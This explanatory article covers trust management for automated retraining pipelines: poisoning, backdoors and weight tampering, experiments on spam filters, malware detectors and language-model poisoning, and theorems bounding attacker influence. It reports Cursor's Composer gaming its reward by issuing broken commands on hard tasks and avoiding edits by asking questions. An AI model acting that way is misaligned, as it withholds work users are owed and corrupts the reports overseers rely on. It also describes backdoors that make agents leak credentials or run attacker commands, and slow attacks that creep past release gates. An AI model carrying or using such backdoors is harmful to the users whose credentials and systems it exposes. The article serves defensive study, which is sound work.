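# Trust management for automated retraining: scoring incoming data and checking model weights

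## How automated retraining works and what can be tampered with

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training procedure adjusts until the model fits a set of example data. After training, customers change their habits, malware writers release new programs and sensors age, so the model becomes less accurate. Engineers call such changes in the data "drift" and usually respond by retraining the model on newer data. An automated retraining pipeline is software that collects new data, trains an updated model on it and puts that model into service, often before anyone has looked at the data or the result.

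Anyone who can influence the data, or reach the files that hold the weights, can influence what the model does. Trust management is the set of mechanisms that decide how far a pipeline may rely on each batch of data, and on each new set of weights, before either takes effect. The term comes from network security. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) used it for deciding whether a set of credentials satisfies a security policy. IEEE's overview *Trust Management* adds reputation, a score computed from past behaviour that can count against a misbehaving party even when its credentials are valid. Retraining pipelines can use both kinds of evidence. A signature on a weights file is a credential, while a trust score (a number for how far a data source may be relied on) usually works like a reputation.

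### One retraining cycle

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline step by step. The pipeline makes a prediction for each record in a stream and receives the correct answer, called the label, after a delay. In the paper's worked example, the delay is 800 records.

The cycle starts when a statistical detector finds a change in the model's errors. The pipeline then retrains only if at least 70% of the records in the planned training window have labels and the model has lost a set amount of accuracy compared with its level before the drift. If either condition fails, the pipeline alerts a human operator and keeps the old model running. If both hold, it trains a new model on up to 2,700 records, all from after the estimated start of the drift.

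The result is a candidate model, which must pass a set of automatic checks, called the release gate, before it replaces the model in service. Here the gate is a canary, a trial on live traffic. The candidate receives one record in five at first, then all of them, while the old model stays in memory for comparison. The pipeline rolls back to the old model if the candidate's accuracy falls too far below the old one's, if the candidate does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt. Data count as corrupt if a feature's mean or variance lies more than three standard deviations from its historical baseline, too many values are missing, or a feature is stuck at one value. To replace the old model, the candidate must also have a small lead on the records where exactly one of the two models was right. With 100 such records, a lead of 55 to 45 is enough.

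Waiting for labels takes 2,690 records at the default settings and the canary takes another 3,700, so a full cycle lasts about 6,400 records. Sadeghian and colleagues ran the system on 13 data streams and scored it by correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for a single wrong prediction, removing the canary raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, so an operator who has never been attacked has some reason to leave it out.

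Many published designs are simpler. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) notes that teams often retrain on a fixed schedule or at a fixed drift threshold. Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, add up six weighted measures of change and retrain when the total passes a threshold. One of the six is the Population Stability Index, which sorts a feature's values into bins and sums (p − q) × ln(p/q) over them, where p and q are the old and new shares of records in each bin. If a feature used to split evenly between two bins and now splits 75 to 25, the index is 0.27, just above the customary alarm level of 0.25. After an alarm, a "data mixer" combines the new data with the old training set, and automated testing and deployment follow. None of the listed components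 screens the new data for hostile records. *SmartMLOps Studio* (2025) also goes from a drift alarm to deployment without manual intervention. In pipelines like these, an attacker who can shift the incoming data can also choose when the model retrains.

A deployed model affects the data that will train its successor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial case that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Composer is the coding model of the software company Cursor. Its training pipeline collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the updated model. The cycle takes about five hours.

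This loop went wrong twice with no attacker involved. At first the pipeline discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Those examples never earned a negative reward, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell until staff noticed and changed the reward. In the first case the weak point was a data filter, since the examples a filter discards also affect what the model learns.

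### Why people often cannot supervise the cycle

The most obvious reason to automate retraining is the volume of new data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, or six to seven a second, and reports that security vendors have moved from manual analysis to automated collection and retraining.

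Sending only the doubtful items to a person can still leave a lot of work. Dolejš and colleagues built a filter of three models that must all agree before a file enters the training set. In a preliminary test on 12,500 files, it kept 84.5% of the clean data, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean items wrongly flagged, was 15.5%. At that rate, a feed of 560,000 clean files a day would leave analysts about 87,000 to review. This is only a rough guide because the test was preliminary, but even a rate ten times lower would keep a large team busy.

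Reviews also have to keep pace with retraining. A reviewer would have to finish checking each Composer update within five hours. Other systems lack a constant connection. *Trust-Based Cloud Machine Learning Model Selection For Industrial IoT* (Qolomany, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) considers models trained in the cloud and sent back to run on devices that are only sometimes online, so an operator may be unable to recall a bad update. *Trusting Data Updates to Drone-Based Model Evolution* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues) considers drone swarms that fly missions in hostile environments and train on data from several organisations that may not trust one another.

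Sometimes no reviewer could judge the labels, even with time to spare. Only the Composer user knows whether their own reaction was sincere. Expert review of the data also has limits. The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies warn in *AI Data Security* (2025) that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect what a machine learns from them.

### Poisoning, backdoors and weight tampering

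Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. According to the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the attacker needs to control only some of the training data. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker does not control the labels. When a system learns from live traffic, anyone who can send it traffic can try to poison it. *WAPP* (2026), a design for web firewalls that learn their rules from incoming requests, therefore treats the training population as part of the attack surface.

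Whether an attacker needs inside access depends on where the training data come from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that an outsider can poison public web data, but that poisoning the private data sets companies use for later stages of training normally requires an insider. They make an exception for models that keep learning from their users. An attacker could get such a model to give undesirable answers, give each one a "thumbs up", and shift its behaviour without breaking into anything. In principle, any loop that trains on user reactions is vulnerable to this attack.

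A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to NIST, an attacker who plants one through data needs access to the training data to teach the model the trigger, and later to the deployed model's inputs to present it. An attacker who controls the training code or the weights can also plant a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss backdoors because the test inputs do not contain the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, one of which would never appear in the developer's tests.

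Weight tampering bypasses the training data: the attacker changes the weights directly or replaces the whole model. NIST calls attacks "model poisoning" when the adversary controls the model's parameters. It finds them most often in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants send weight updates to a central server. In other settings, the attacker needs write access to the training machines, the registry that stores model versions, or the channel that delivers updates. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for brain-computer interfaces, states that an intruder with such access could substitute a malicious model or corrupt the retraining loop so that safety-critical behaviour degrades gradually.

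Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude changes to weights, such as setting many of them to zero, than about swaps. They consider crude changes easy to catch because developers save snapshots during training and log the error at each one, so sudden damage stands out. But this check depends on an expected error curve, which is less settled in a pipeline that replaces its weights several times a day. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre notes in *Principles for the security of machine learning* that malicious changes are hard to tell from legitimate updates when data sets and models change regularly.

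### Three questions about a set of weights

People who ask whether a model file is trustworthy may have any of three questions in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature ties that fingerprint to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NCSC advises operators to record hashes or signatures of trained models and to keep a known safe version to return to. NSA recommends that whoever revises a data set also sign the revision, and that a training run abort if the database fails its certificate check. These checks take little compute and show exactly whether a file has been swapped since it was signed.

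A signature on model weights shows who vouched for the file, but not whether the declared training produced it. An employee with access to the signing key could train a different model at home and sign that. To rule this out, an operator needs provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it, and a reason to believe that record. One such reason is attestation, which is signed evidence, often from protected hardware, of what software ran on which inputs.

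Model weights can contain a backdoor even when the file is intact and its provenance is accurate. This can happen when an outsider's poisoned records arrive through the normal feed and the pipeline trains on them exactly as declared, then signs the result. Only an examination of the data or the model itself could find the backdoor. Such an examination covers one particular file, so the operator still needs the hash to be sure that the file in service is the one that passed.

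### Why a loop is weaker than a single training run

A small calculation shows how repetition helps an attacker. Let the model be a single number m, a running mean that starts at 0, which is also the true value. Each round a batch arrives with average b, and the pipeline updates the model:

new m = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × b

The gate rejects any batch more than 1 unit away from the current m.

In a single round, the attacker can shift the mean by at most 0.1 units. Shifting it by 5 units would require a batch 50 units away, which the gate would reject.

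If the attacker supplies every batch and always places it exactly 1 unit above the current mean, the update becomes 0.9 × m + 0.1 × (m + 1), which is m + 0.1. After 50 rounds, the mean has moved from 0 to 5 and the gate has not rejected a single batch. The gate applies its rule correctly each time, but it measures distance from a mean that the attacker keeps moving. By round 11, the mean has already reached 1.1, so the gate would reject an honest batch at 0 as too far away. From then on, it blocks the data that could repair the model.

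The attacker does not need to control every batch. If two of every three batches are hostile and the rest are honest batches at 0, the mean passes 1 in round 20, the gate rejects the honest batch in round 21, and honest batches no longer hold the mean back after that. If hostile and honest batches alternate, the honest ones keep the mean below 1 indefinitely. These numbers do not carry over to real models, which have far more than one parameter and train on noisy data. Experiments can show how far a gradual attack gets in practice, and in some settings proofs can too.

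Testing the candidate does not help if the test data come from the same stream as the training data. Suppose the release gate scores each candidate on a held-out part of the latest batch. In each of 50 rounds, the old model is 1 unit from that batch and the candidate is 0.9 units from it, so the candidate looks like an improvement every time, while its distance from the true value grows to 5 units. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge the underlying weakness in their own canary, which passes the candidate whenever it beats the old model, even if drift has degraded both. Their absolute floor, a comparison with always guessing the most common answer, uses the same live traffic. They also update their corruption baseline only from records that pass the checks, which should keep out gross faults, but every batch in the running-mean attack passes the check.

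The attack also defeats the common rule of thumb, suggested by NSA, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. The rule is sensible against attackers who act quickly, but a slow attack will look like drift.

A fixed anchor would stop this attack. If the gate measured every batch from the original 0, the mean could creep towards 1 but never pass it. A reference set, a small body of data that the operator has checked and treats as clean, can anchor the release test in the same way. But a gate anchored at 0 will also reject honest data once the true value has moved by more than 1 unit, and retraining is meant to keep up with such changes. Someone therefore has to decide when the anchor may move, and on what evidence.

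## Experiments that attack a retraining loop

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns a spam score for each word in its training mail, then combines the scores of the words in a new message to classify it as spam, legitimate or "unsure". They assumed an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, such as weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker could only send email, which was always correctly labelled as spam in the training data.

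The attack messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Training on these messages raised the words' spam scores, so legitimate mail that used the same words began to look like spam. Adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 others made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A cap on message length would have weakened this version of the attack, because at 2% of the mail, the attack messages contained about six times as many words as the whole original training set.

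A narrower attack aimed to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack messages in a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. This attack also got past RONI, a defence that rejects messages that make the filter worse, because it affected only a future message that RONI could not test.

### A malware detector retrained on mislabelled files

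Dolejš and colleagues built their three-model filter to protect a detector of Windows malware. They used 40% of their data to train the detector, 20% as an incoming feed, 20% to train the filter and 20% for the final test. The attacker could not see the detector or its private training data, but knew which file features the detector measured. Using a stand-in model trained on public data, the attacker altered real malware so that it still ran but looked more like ordinary software. The researchers then added the altered files to the training set with the label "benign" and retrained the detector once.

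The results for the clean detector and for the heaviest and lightest alterations were:

| Poison in the training data | Share of training data | Recall | False-positive rate | ROC AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.947 | 0.032 | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
| Heavily altered malware | 6.73% | 0.931 | 0.020 | 0.9922 | 0.700 |
| Lightly altered malware | 2.85% | 0.860 | 0.009 | 0.9918 | 0.794 |

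Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector catches. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the clean detector missed 53 and the one trained on lightly altered malware missed 140.

The last two columns suggest that the model itself degraded less than the drop in recall implies. ROC AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen clean one, barely changed. The threshold, the score above which the detector flags a file, rose from 0.597 to 0.794. With a higher threshold, the detector catches less malware and raises fewer false alarms, and the false-positive rate did fall by more than two thirds. Much of the lost recall may therefore come from the higher threshold.

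Dolejš and colleagues tuned the detector to a target false-positive rate of 0.5%. If the pipeline measures that rate on poisoned data, every malicious file with a benign label and a high score counts as a false positive, and the threshold has to rise to remove it. This could also explain why light alterations did more damage with less poison, since lightly altered malware probably still scores like malware. Dolejš and colleagues offer a related explanation, that such files lie closer to the boundary between the two classes.

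An operator could check the retrained weights by resetting the threshold on a reference set with trusted labels. If recall recovered, the weights would be mostly sound. But ROC AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide damage at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice. Comparing the detectors' recall at the same false-positive rate would show whether the weights were damaged, but the paper does not make this comparison.

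The attack depended on the wrong labels. When the altered files entered with the label "malicious", performance stayed stable, so the experiment mostly measures the damage from a failed labelling step. Such failures are plausible where no person assigns the labels. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents a method for retraining malware detectors on their own predicted labels, lists targeted poisoning as an open challenge.

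The filter's three models look at a file's byte distribution, its content (such as text strings) and its structure. Together they stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered samples but also rejected 15.5% of clean data. The structural model alone caught 94.2%, compared with 25.0% and 18.4% for the other two. In a separate test, it also had the lowest false-positive rate of the three, 4.8%, compared with 17.6% for the byte model. Against this attack, using only the structural model would have lowered detection by 1.4 percentage points and probably kept much more clean data. The reason to keep the other two is that an attacker who knew about the structural check would design files to pass it.

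The filter's performance on the lightly altered samples, which did the most damage, is less clear. Dolejš and colleagues write that the structural model detects these samples well too, but they give a rate only for the heaviest alterations. They also do not report the recall of a detector retrained on the filtered feed.

### Poison with correct labels

Careful labelling may not be enough, despite the stable result with correct labels. The system in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) asks analysts to label the new apps that its model handles worst. The paper describes how an attacker could design apps that the system is likely to pick. Even if the analysts label them correctly, these apps might shift the classifier's boundary slowly enough for other malware to get through. Chen and colleagues call defending such systems an open problem.

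Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested an attack on a malware classifier's retraining loop in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Their defender retrains the classifier on the recent files that a drift detector ranks as most unusual, and always labels them correctly. The attacker knows 10% of the original training data, adds a fixed pattern of changes to harmless programs and submits them. If the classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless software, malware that carries the same pattern may be classified as harmless too.

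When the pattern was limited to 50 features in Android apps, about 72% of the malware carrying it evaded an unpoisoned classifier. After retraining with 4,000 poisoned files, about 87% did. Correct labels therefore did not prevent the attack, although most of its success came from the pattern itself. With larger patterns, nearly all the malware evaded the classifier with or without poisoning, so it is hard to tell from those results how much retraining contributed.

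To succeed fully, the malware also had to avoid the drift detector, because a human analyst would inspect the 500 most unusual files. Adding more poisoned files sometimes helped the defender. Some of the detectors use an autoencoder, a model that compresses each file into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Yang and colleagues argue that many similar poisoned files fill the small region where the autoencoder places harmless software, so it moves files with the pattern outwards to tell them apart, which makes them look unusual. In one configuration, the average distance from the centre of the harmless class rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. A larger autoencoder trained on the same data did not show this increase, so an operator cannot rely on the effect.

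### Learners that update on every record

Some systems update the model after each new record instead of in a separate retraining step. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned five such learners on a data set of network traffic from connected devices. One attack swapped the labels of training records, and the other added random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range without changing the labels. The published tables give results with 0%, 40% and 100% of the training records poisoned.

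The scores before any attack make the results hard to interpret. Three of the five learners had an accuracy of exactly 0.942, and their other scores also matched. A program that always named the more common class would get these scores if that class made up 94.2% of the test data. Two of the three kept the same scores after the attacker swapped 40% of the labels. A learner that always guessed the common class would do the same, because that class would still be the more common one after the swap, so the unchanged scores may not show robustness. With every label swapped, all three scored 0.058, the accuracy of always naming the rarer class.

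The 40% attack did lower the accuracy of the other two learners, from 0.898 to 0.191 and from 0.936 to 0.286. Noise did much less harm, and all five learners had an accuracy of at least 0.934 at the 100% rate.

The defence in the study, adversarial training, gives the learner extra records that have gone through the same kind of attack. Its best result against label swapping came when the attacker had swapped every label. One learner's accuracy rose from 0.055 to 0.906, which is still below what always guessing the most common class would score. But with no attack, the defence cut the same learner's accuracy from 0.936 to 0.112. Both results make sense if there are only two classes, because swapping a swapped label then restores the correct one. The extra records would be correctly labelled when the attacker had swapped every label and wrongly labelled when the data were clean. An operator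 who does not know whether an attack is under way could not safely use this defence.

Nwokoye and colleagues also ran drift detectors on the learners' output. No alarm coincided with a record whose label the attacker had swapped, but this result does not show much about whether alarms can reveal poisoning. At the 100% rate, where every training label was wrong, the detector raised up to ten alarms and still none matched, so the alarms and the swapped labels may have belonged to different records. On clean data, the most sensitive detector raised 13 alarms for each of three learners, so an alarm alone is weak evidence of an attack.

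### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Most of these studies measure poison as a share of the training data, which suggests that enough honest data would dilute it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that idea on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. The documents were meant to teach the models a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

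At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples. When the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

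If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training set, a fixed percentage cap on each data source becomes weaker as the data grow. A cap of 0.1% admits 1,000 documents from one source when the training set has a million, and 10,000 when it has ten million.

However, the number 250 does not carry over to other behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Their backdoor made an AI agent, a model that can run commands, leak the user's credentials. Again, the number of poisoned examples predicted whether the backdoor took hold, but their share of the data did not. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were close to half of the data, and it became common from about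 1,000.

The clean examples did help keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker who fills a small batch with mostly poisoned examples is therefore easier to catch.

The *SilentCall* runs also show that a backdoor may be hard to detect from a training log. Four runs used the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples and differed only in random seed. Their final training losses, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, were within 0.007 of one another, but the backdoor worked on 23% of triggered requests in one run and 99.7% in another. A release gate that checks only training loss would have treated the four models alike.

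Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. They found only that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They poisoned 0.1% of the text in the first training stage, then put each model through three clean stages to make it a command-line agent. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

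The backdoor survived the clean training stages. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. Allowing 32 attempts favours the attacker, but a deployed agent may well encounter the trigger many times. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion, although all three trained on the same amount of text. A rarer trigger, planted in material that the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

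Hu and colleagues also tried the rarer trigger with far fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, again within 32 attempts. With about 50,000, it worked on 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of the two may be chance, but 2,500 documents clearly did not give the attacker a reliable backdoor here. Souly and colleagues' result is better read as a claim that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs depends on the behaviour being implanted, but for a given behaviour does not rise much as clean data is added.

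Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor may survive later rounds of training on clean data. Capability tests would not have revealed it, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after the first stage, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

### Poisoning through user ratings

Pipelines that learn from users' reactions, such as Cursor's, are vulnerable to the "thumbs up" attack that Banerjee and Aarne described. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on two language models with 7 billion parameters. The attacker writes prompts and rates the answers but cannot write the answers, so the model must sometimes produce the false or harmful text itself for the attacker to approve. With suitable prompts, the two models produced the text the attacker wanted in 47% to 68% of attempts, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, did so in 43%.

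In the basic experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 rated examples to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so at 51% the model no longer reliably chose the true statement but had not clearly adopted the false one. The test with fake financial news is stronger evidence because the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The rate was still 73% when 100 hostile ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, which fits the finding that dilution helps little.

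When the model had to answer in its own words, the invented animal and the fake news mostly disappeared. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, it went back to its earlier answers. Even with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. But in open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the poisoned model's solutions switched off a standard security check after training on the same 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, the more serious risk is to coding assistants, whose training data already contain many insecure practices.

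The effect also depends on the training method. With a second common method, it shrank to about 11% in multiple-choice questions, and 5% of open answers contained the false content. An operator would care about this difference, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable.

The experiments used simulated rating logs, not a live service. A real service might limit how many ratings one account can give or drop near-identical prompts, and the study did not test whether 200 hostile ratings would get past these defenses. General test scores hardly changed, so a gate based on them would not have stopped the update.

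### Many rounds, realistic access and defenders who respond

Nearly all of these experiments poison a model and then measure it after one training run. One exception is a project on Android malware classifiers that retrain as new apps arrive. In *RPAL*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) say they are the first to measure how a classifier recovers from poisoning over time. They found that ordinary retraining can repair some of the damage, and that heavier poisoning delays the repair. Their later study, *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning*, reports a recovery rate of 70% and an average recovery time of nine months, which is a long time for a malware detector to perform poorly. The study leaves poisoning that takes account of time to future work, so it does not show how a classifier would fare against an attacker who keeps adapting.

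The stream learners of Nwokoye and colleagues did update continuously, but the attacker altered records at a fixed rate and did not adapt as the model changed. So none of these studies tests the patient attack in the running-mean example, where the attacker chooses each hostile batch based on how far the model has already moved.

The results on document counts suggest one way that many rounds of retraining could help an attacker. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents and an attacker gets five past the filter in each round. A pipeline that keeps all its old data and trains from scratch each time will hold 250 after 50 rounds. One that trains only on the last ten rounds will never hold more than 50, but if it starts each round from the previous weights, the model may retain some of what it learned from documents since deleted. Souly and colleagues varied how they spread the poison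 within a single training run, but no experiment in this section spreads it over successive releases.

The attacker's access also varies widely and often exceeds what an outsider would have. The attacker in the SpamBayes study only had to send mail. Dolejš and colleagues' attacker needs the labelling step to fail. Yang and colleagues let the attacker supply every new file in the retraining set, to isolate the effect of poison. Pallakonda and colleagues' attacker runs the whole training process. These are reasonable ways to study what hostile data do once they are inside the loop, but the success rates do not measure how likely an attack is. Records of real incidents are better evidence for that.

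Finally, defenders in these experiments rarely respond to the attack. Nelson and colleagues tried one simple response, recalculating the spam filter's thresholds from its training data. Legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail. In the other experiments, the operator does not roll back a bad model, trace the poisoned data to its source or block that source. Attackers rarely respond to defences either. In Dolejš and colleagues' experiment, the attacker wanted the altered malware to get past the filter, but tuned it only against the stand-in model trained on public data.

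A simple rollback would probably stop some of these attacks and miss others. The lightly altered malware lowered the detector's accuracy from 95.8% to 92.6%. A release gate could detect that drop if it tested the candidate model on files with trustworthy labels. The same gate would have passed the agents with Hu and colleagues' backdoor, because they performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

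## What theorems guarantee when some training data is hostile

Unlike an experiment, which tests one attack against one system, a theorem can limit the effect of every attack of a certain kind, including attacks nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold in the pipeline. Most of these assumptions are about what the attacker cannot do, such as supply more than a certain share of the data or backdate a record.

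### How far repeated updates can move a model

Kloft and Laskov analysed a very simple model that keeps retraining itself in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010). The detector stores the mean of its training data, called the centroid, and flags any item farther than a fixed radius from it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious item outside the radius, and sends other items to drag the centroid towards that one. The attacker knows the algorithm and, at all times, the centroid's location.

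The attacker's best strategy is to place each item exactly one radius from the current centroid, in the direction of the malicious item, as in the running-mean example. How far the centroid moves depends on how the detector treats old data. Suppose the detector starts with n items and the attacker supplies every new one. If the detector keeps everything, i hostile items move the centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, because each new item counts for less as the data set grows. Moving it 5 radii takes at least 147 times as many items as the detector started with. If the detector instead gives each new item a fixed weight of 1/n, so that old data gradually lose influence, the centroid moves i/n radii, and five times the starting number is enough. However, a detector that keeps all its data also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes.

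Both results give the attacker the whole stream. Now let the attacker control only a share ν of it. A hostile item moves the centroid 1/n radii towards the target. An honest item moves it back by D/n on average, where D is the distance it has already moved, because honest items still average out at the original centre. The two effects balance when

ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν / (1 − ν)

If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic, the expected displacement of the centroid never exceeds about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts.

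This argument assumes that the detector goes on learning from every honest item, even those that now fall outside the radius. A real detector would reject them, which weakens the pull back to the centre. Kloft and Laskov's main theorem drops the assumption and adds a safeguard. If the false-positive rate rises above a limit α, the operator restores a safe centroid and stops the updates. The cap then becomes

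(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 5% hostile traffic and a false-positive limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly worse than before. The safeguard needs a good estimate of the false-positive rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back before training on it, for example for 24 hours. The estimate also has to come from items known to be honest, because the attacker's items all fall inside the radius and counting them would make the rate look lower than it is.

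The theorem predicted real behaviour well. In tests on recorded web traffic, 20 kinds of exploit lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. The formula implies that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, to get one accepted. For an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

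The theorem requires honest data to come from a fixed distribution centred on the starting point. In a retraining pipeline, the assumption most likely to fail is that this distribution stays fixed. Once the honest mean moves, the cap no longer separates legitimate from hostile movement.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extend this kind of guarantee to other models. Their attacker sees the model after every update and then chooses the next hostile item, and each item has a fixed probability of being hostile. To get a bound, they assign a number, λ, to every possible state of the model. They then find the largest possible value, over all states and all permitted hostile items, of

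harm done by the current model + expected change in λ at the next update

The changes in λ add up to its final value minus its starting value, which is negligible when averaged over many updates, so the long-run average harm cannot exceed that largest value. Any choice of λ gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives one too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues found workable choices for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers. In tests on image classifiers with 1% to 5% hostile data, every attack they tried did less damage than the bound allowed. They leave deep networks to future work.

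When they estimate a mean, they require hostile items to lie within a fixed distance of the true mean, whereas Kloft and Laskov's attacker measures from the current centroid. This is the difference between a fixed anchor and a moving one. With a fixed anchor one radius wide, the same balancing argument caps the displacement at ν:

| Hostile share of the data | Cap with a moving anchor | Cap with a fixed anchor |
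|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 radii | 0.05 radii |
| 15% | 0.18 radii | 0.15 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius | 0.5 radii |
| 67% | 2 radii | 0.67 radii |

The moving-anchor figures assume that the detector still accepts all honest items. A fixed anchor makes little difference when the attacker controls a small share of the stream, but a large difference when the attacker controls most of it.

### Weighting sources against a reference set

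These bounds treat all incoming items alike, but an operator often knows which source sent each one. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) derived a rule for how much weight to give each source in training. The rule relies on a reference set that represents the real task.

The rule first measures each source's discrepancy from the reference set, which is the largest gap between a model's error on the source and its error on the reference set, over all models the training procedure could produce. A high discrepancy means that some model does well on one set and badly on the other. To estimate it, Konstantinov and Lampert flip the labels in one of the two sets and train a classifier on both together. The classifier can succeed only if its predictions match the original labels in one set and contradict them in the other.

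Their theorem limits how much worse the trained model can be than the best available one. With high probability, the gap is at most the sum of three terms: one for the complexity of the model class, one for the weighted average discrepancy and one for the amount of data in use. The weights barely affect the first term, so the rule ignores it and picks the weights α that minimise

α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + λ × √(α₁²/m₁ + α₂²/m₂ + …)

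Here d is a source's discrepancy and m is its number of records. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The setting λ controls how much the rule favours using more data, and the operator tunes it on the reference set.

The solution has a simple form. There is a cutoff c, and any source with a discrepancy above c gets no weight. Every other source gets a weight proportional to m × (c − d). The cutoff is the value at which m × (c − d)², added up over the sources below it, equals λ². Here is a case with three sources and λ = 10:

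| Source | Records | Discrepancy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0 |

The cutoff is 0.35, because 1,000 × 0.30² + 1,000 × 0.10² = 100. A gets 75% of the weight and B gets 25%. The minimised quantity is 0.35, compared with 0.37 for training on A alone and 0.48 for pooling all records. A would get all the weight if λ were close to zero. As λ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to the size of each source, which would give C two thirds.

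C cannot gain any weight by sending more records, because a source above the cutoff gets none regardless of its size. But if C lowered its discrepancy to 0.05, it would get 80% of the weight and B would get none.

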